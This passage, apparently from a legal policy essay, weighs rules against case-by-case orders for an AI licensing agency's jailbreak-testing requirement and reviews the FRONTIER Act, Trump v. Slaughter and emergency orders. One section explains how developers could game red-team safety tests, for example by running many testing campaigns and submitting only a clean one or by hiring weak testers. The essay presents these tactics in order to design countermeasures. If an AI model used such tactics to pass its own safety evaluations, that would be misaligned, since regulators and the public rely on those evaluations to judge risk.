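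The argument about competitors is stronger when companies apply at different times. Suppose the agency licensed Developer C in January after 300 hours of testing, then told A in March that it needed 1,000. C could sell its model while A was still testing. With a rule, the agency could give C and every other licensee the same deadline to complete the missing hours. Without one, it could order each licensee separately to do so, but it would have to start several proceedings and might finish them months apart.

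However, requiring the same number of testing hours from different companies can be unfair. A thousand hours may be too few for a model that anybody can use and too many for one that A offers only to 40 vetted laboratories. A rule can deal with some of these differences through categories and waivers, but the agency has to foresee the categories. Cost is a minor issue for companies of this size. At $300 an hour, 1,000 hours of testing would cost $300,000, which is 0.03 percent of $1 billion. Developers would care much more about a delayed release, which would depend on how quickly the agency read the results.

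### How long a criterion lasts

The Labor Board's treatment of graduate students shows how unstable policy can become when an agency makes it in individual cases. In 2000 the Board decided that students who teach at private universities are employees with a right to unionize. It decided in 2004 that they aren't, and in 2016 that they are. Both reversals came after a different party's appointees had gained a majority on the Board. In 2019 the Board tried to exclude the students again, this time by rule. It hadn't finished when the presidency changed parties, and it withdrew the proposal in 2021. If the Board had decided a case instead, it could probably have completed the reversal in time.

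An AI criterion would face the same pressure, which the Supreme Court has recently increased. In March 2025 President Trump fired Federal Trade Commission member Rebecca Slaughter, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to the Court's opinion, which Hickman and colleagues reprint in part, he told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

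On June 29, the Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a statute against private parties, and that the president must be able to remove the officials who do this. The Court therefore overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The three dissenters thought the Court had upset more than a century of law and practice.

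The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers that the Court treated as executive: issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. An AI licensing agency would probably have all of them. The same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal without cause because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. The Court didn't decide whether a president can directly fire officials below an agency's head, who might include the officers conducting A's hearing.

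Under *Slaughter*, a president who disliked the agency's denial of A's license could replace its head, and the new head could reopen the case. If the 1,000-hour requirement came only from earlier orders, the new head could license A on 600 hours by acknowledging the change and giving a good reason for it. If a rule set the requirement, the new head could lawfully do so only by first amending the rule or granting a waiver that the rule allowed.

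Shapiro pointed out that courts hold an agency to its own regulations more strictly than to its earlier decisions, which gives the agency a reason to avoid making rules.

There are three serious objections to the claim that rules last longer. The first is that agencies reverse rules too. The Labor Board has repeatedly changed its test for when two companies jointly employ the same workers. It changed the test in a case in August 2015, changed it back in another in December 2017, and withdrew that second decision in February 2018 because a member should not have taken part. It then turned to rules, adopting one in 2020 and a contrary one in October 2023, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the second before it took effect. Rulemaking slowed the reversals but didn't end them. The Board changed its position three times in 30 months by individual decision, then completed one change and failed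 at another in the six years that followed.

Another objection is that a president can leave a rule in place and tell officials to ignore it, as happened with BIS's diffusion rule for 18 months. This is harder if a statute forbids releasing a model without a license, because the agency would have to issue one, and a license that ignored the 1,000-hour rule would be unlawful. A competitor that had paid for all 1,000 hours would have a motive to sue, and probably standing. But the agency could still decline to pursue developers that released models without a license, much as FDA tolerated unauthorized e-cigarettes for years. A developer that relied on such leniency would risk penalties under the next administration.

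The objection I find hardest to answer is that a rule protects bad criteria as firmly as good ones. If the agency adopted 100 hours under pressure from developers, a later head who wanted 1,000 would face the same comments, White House review and lawsuits. The *Slaughter* majority would add that voters elect a president to control policy, so a change in policy after an election is not a defect. A criterion is worth making durable only if the agency has good evidence for it and that evidence is unlikely to go out of date soon. The 1,000-hour figure fails both tests at first, though a requirement that testers be independent of the developer might pass them.

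The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit presidential influence through procedure, such as by requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present or more than a bare majority to agree. For example, Congress could require four votes out of five to license a developer that had not met the published criteria. Quorum requirements are risky in licensing because an agency without a quorum can't grant licenses. For most of 2025, the Labor Board had too few members to decide cases after the president fired one of them. If this happened to an AI agency, developers would have to stop releasing new models or release them illegally. Congress could let career staff license any developer that met every published criterion and require the commissioners' votes only for exceptions. That would work only if the criteria were precise enough for staff to apply without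 making policy, which is a reason to set them by rule.

### Whether precise tests invite gaming

Schuett and co-authors recognize that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but that complying with them can become a box-ticking exercise. Because a test measures safety only indirectly, a developer that knows exactly what the test measures can improve its result without making its model much safer.

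Developers have already found ways to improve their results on public comparisons of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that tries many versions and publishes the best score will usually look better than one that tries once.

The same tactic would work on the 1,000-hour test. Suppose a model has only a 5 percent chance of passing it. If its developer commissioned ten separate campaigns from different testing firms, it would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one clean result, and it could submit only that one. The developer could also hire weak testers. If they found jailbreaks half as fast as skilled testers, 1,000 hours of their work would be equivalent to only 500 hours of skilled testing.

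People who make this argument usually conclude that regulators should keep their criteria general and use judgment in each case. That would stop some gaming, but a secret or shifting test would also let officials favor one company and leave applicants unable to prepare. The argument also applies to case-by-case decisions, because B could game the 1,000-hour figure just as easily if the agency published it in a license order.

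A better response is to write more of the testing procedure into the criterion. The agency could require developers to register every campaign before it starts and report all the results, so that A would have to disclose its nine failures along with its one success. The agency, rather than the developer, could choose the testers. It could also keep the attack prompts secret and publish everything else.

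Even with these measures, some developers might train their models to resist the style of attack that the agency's testers favored, so the testers would have to keep changing their methods. The agency would then need to explain how results compare from year to year. Still, gaming a registered campaign run by testers the developer didn't choose would be much harder than picking the best of ten.

### Three designs for the jailbreak criterion

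Three designs cover most of the practical ways to combine rulemaking with case-by-case decisions. An agency could fix the 1,000 hours by rule and allow waivers. It could decide the first cases without a rule and publish its orders as precedent. Or it could set a minimum by rule and publish extra criteria for comment whenever a developer applies to license a system with important new features.

| Design | Who decides | When | Who can object |
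|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with waivers | The agency's head, after comments and White House review; the head also rules on waivers | The number before anyone applies under it; waivers during each application | Anyone, to the proposed number; to a waiver, the applicant and whomever the agency admits |
| Decisions published as precedent | The agency's head, in each license order | From the first application | The applicant; later applicants, in their own cases; outsiders if the agency invites them |
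| Minimum by rule, with noticed criteria for novel systems | The agency's head, by rule for the minimum and by separate notice for each novel system | The minimum before anyone applies under it; extra criteria before the agency decides the application | Anyone, to the minimum and to each proposed set of extra criteria |

Under a rule with waivers, Developer A would know the required number before it planned its tests. If it had only 600 clean hours and a monitor, it would ask for a waiver. The agency would publish its decision, and Developer B could ask for the same treatment.

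This design protects best against a new agency head who wants to help a friend or punish an enemy, provided the rule sets strict grounds for waivers. Its main weakness is that the agency would have nothing to apply until it finished the rule, probably two to four years after Congress acted. The agency would also have to commit to a number when it knew least. With five developers, waivers could easily become the normal route. If three developers received them, the agency should rewrite the rule to cover what those three had done. Otherwise, newcomers would face a written requirement that most of the industry didn't meet.

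**Decisions published as precedent.** The agency could start immediately. It would grant or deny A's license, explain what it thought of the 600 hours, and mark the parts of the order that other developers could rely on. Outsiders could comment only if the agency published the question before deciding it and invited briefs.

Security concerns would make the orders less useful. If the agency licensed A because its monitor made up for 400 missing hours, both B and attackers would want to know how the monitor worked. If the agency blacked out that part of the order, B would learn that some monitor had been good enough but not which kind.

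The design also carries the legal risk shown in *Brown-Forman*, where the court refused to enforce a general standard that the agency had announced in a case it could have decided without that standard. Deacon's approach would remove some of this risk. He thinks the decision whether to apply a new policy to the party in the case is a policy choice, so a court would check only that the agency had considered the alternatives and explained its choice. The agency could then license A on 600 hours because A had relied on a staff letter, and announce that it would expect 1,000 from B. Six justices in *Wyman-Gordon* objected to something similar, and Deacon would have courts abandon that part of the decision. An agency would be unwise to assume that courts will agree with him.

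**Minimum by rule, with noticed criteria for novel systems.** The agency could require at least 500 clean hours from every applicant, along with registered campaigns and independent testers. This would be easier to defend than 1,000 hours because the agency would not be claiming that 500 is enough. A model that yields one universal jailbreak per 334 hours would pass a 500-hour test about 22 percent of the time. The rule would have to say plainly that the agency can ask for more. Otherwise, a developer that met the minimum would argue that it had satisfied the law, as nuclear plants successfully did with the cooling limits.

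If A then built a model that could work for several days without supervision, it would report this to the agency before applying. The agency would publish proposed extra criteria, such as tests of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after 72 hours of continuous work. B, safety groups and foreign regulators could comment before the agency finalized the criteria and applied them to A. The FAA's special-class procedure for unusual aircraft works similarly.

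Speed is the largest problem. The FAA needed 16 months to get from proposed to final criteria for Joby. An AI agency could perhaps finish in three months, with a month each for drafting, comments and replies, but only if it had enough skilled staff and little White House review. A developer would also be reluctant to reveal an unreleased model's abilities to competitors through a public notice. The agency could reduce that concern by describing the feature rather than the company, as in "any model that can work unsupervised for more than 24 hours". The notice would then also apply to B, so the agency would in effect be adding to its general rule.

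The agency would also have to define novelty, because developers advertise nearly every frontier model as new. A workable definition would depend on a model's measured abilities or on how the developer releases it, such as publishing weights for the first time. If staff could call any model novel, they could delay a company they disliked by issuing a new notice.

I think the minimum with noticed criteria suits frontier AI best, because outsiders get a say on new kinds of risk before the agency decides, and a later agency head can't quietly drop the basic requirements. But this depends on the agency finishing its notices in months. If each took a year, the rule with waivers would be better, since a developer could at least ask for a decision on evidence it already had.

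### The criteria in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23 as H.R. 9925. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would not require developers to convince the government that a model is safe before releasing it, so it isn't a general licensing scheme.

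The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have to use notice and comment for every regulation. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of enactment, which is far less time than agencies usually take to write contested rules. One would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must write and follow. Another would cover licensing for private evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The under secretary would have to review the framework requirements every year.

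The licenses the bill requires are for evaluators. Every developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which the bill calls "very large", would have to hire a licensed evaluator. An applicant for a license would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The under secretary could license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

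The 1,000-hour test could therefore enter the system through an evaluator's license. One organization might propose 1,000 hours of attack, and another 400 hours with a check of the developer's monitoring. The under secretary's decision on whether each plan was adequate would be an adjudication under the APA. The public could comment on the general rules for evaluators, but expert panels would advise on each evaluator's plan, and the bill doesn't require the under secretary to publish the plan or take comments on it.

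Several evaluators with different methods would make it harder for a developer to prepare for one known test. But a developer would pay its evaluator and could choose the most lenient one. To counter this, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke an evaluator's license if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The license could also end if new technology made the evaluator's methods obsolete. However, the bill would protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove another reason to be strict.

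Timing could also weaken the scheme. Developers would not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take clients. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, very large developers would have at least a year and a half from enactment before they had to hire one.

Developers below the top tier would face less scrutiny. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, points out that outside auditors would check whether "large" developers followed their own frameworks, but not whether the frameworks were good enough.

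Another provision looks more like a developer license. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The APA's definition of a license includes a registration, so a court might well treat this requirement as a license. But the developer would only have to supply its names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the government would not judge its model.

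### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would have the secretary of commerce decide by individual order whether to stop a model. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent.

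A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings of fact and reasons. That order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. Only the federal district court in Washington could review it.

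This procedure would have given Anthropic far more information than the June letter did. An order would have to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state the conditions for lifting the restriction and describe any possible repair. But no court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under the bill they could have begun and ended without a judge considering the facts.

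Other developers would learn about the criteria mainly from final orders, which the secretary would have to publish with sensitive details removed. The bill doesn't require the secretary to publish provisional orders. If Commerce restricted one developer's model for 30 days and then lifted the order, other developers could read the explanation for lifting it but might never see Commerce's reasons for imposing it.

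The bill also gives the secretary an incentive not to publish methods for assessing such risks. If the secretary has published methods, Commerce must apply them before making a final finding and attach the results. Without published methods, Commerce has no such duty. Congress could correct this by requiring the secretary to publish methods, and the notice-and-comment procedure that the bill already prescribes for regulations would suit them well.

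### Anthropic's draft and a proposal for real licenses

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which summarizes that report, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it.

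This isn't a general licensing scheme either. As CNA describes the draft, Congress would define the danger in the statute, evaluators would test for it, and a judge would decide in each case whether to stop the model. CNA mentions no agency rule on how to test. Courts would develop the meaning of an "imminent" risk through their decisions, which would probably be very rare.

Giving the decision to a judge has one clear advantage after *Slaughter*, because the president can't fire federal judges. But the president could stop Commerce from asking for an order. A judge would also know much less about jailbreaks than a specialized agency, and would depend heavily on each side's hired experts. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

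In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would require companies building sophisticated general-purpose AI models to get a license from an independent oversight body. To get one, companies would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The senators did not say whether the body should set the details of those programs by rule or in individual license decisions.

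Two years later the senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which relied on government testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the most powerful developers would have to submit their models to an Energy Department program before putting them on the market. The department already answers to the president. Since *Slaughter*, the independent body in the senators' 2023 framework would too, unless Congress gave it so little power that it could not issue licenses.
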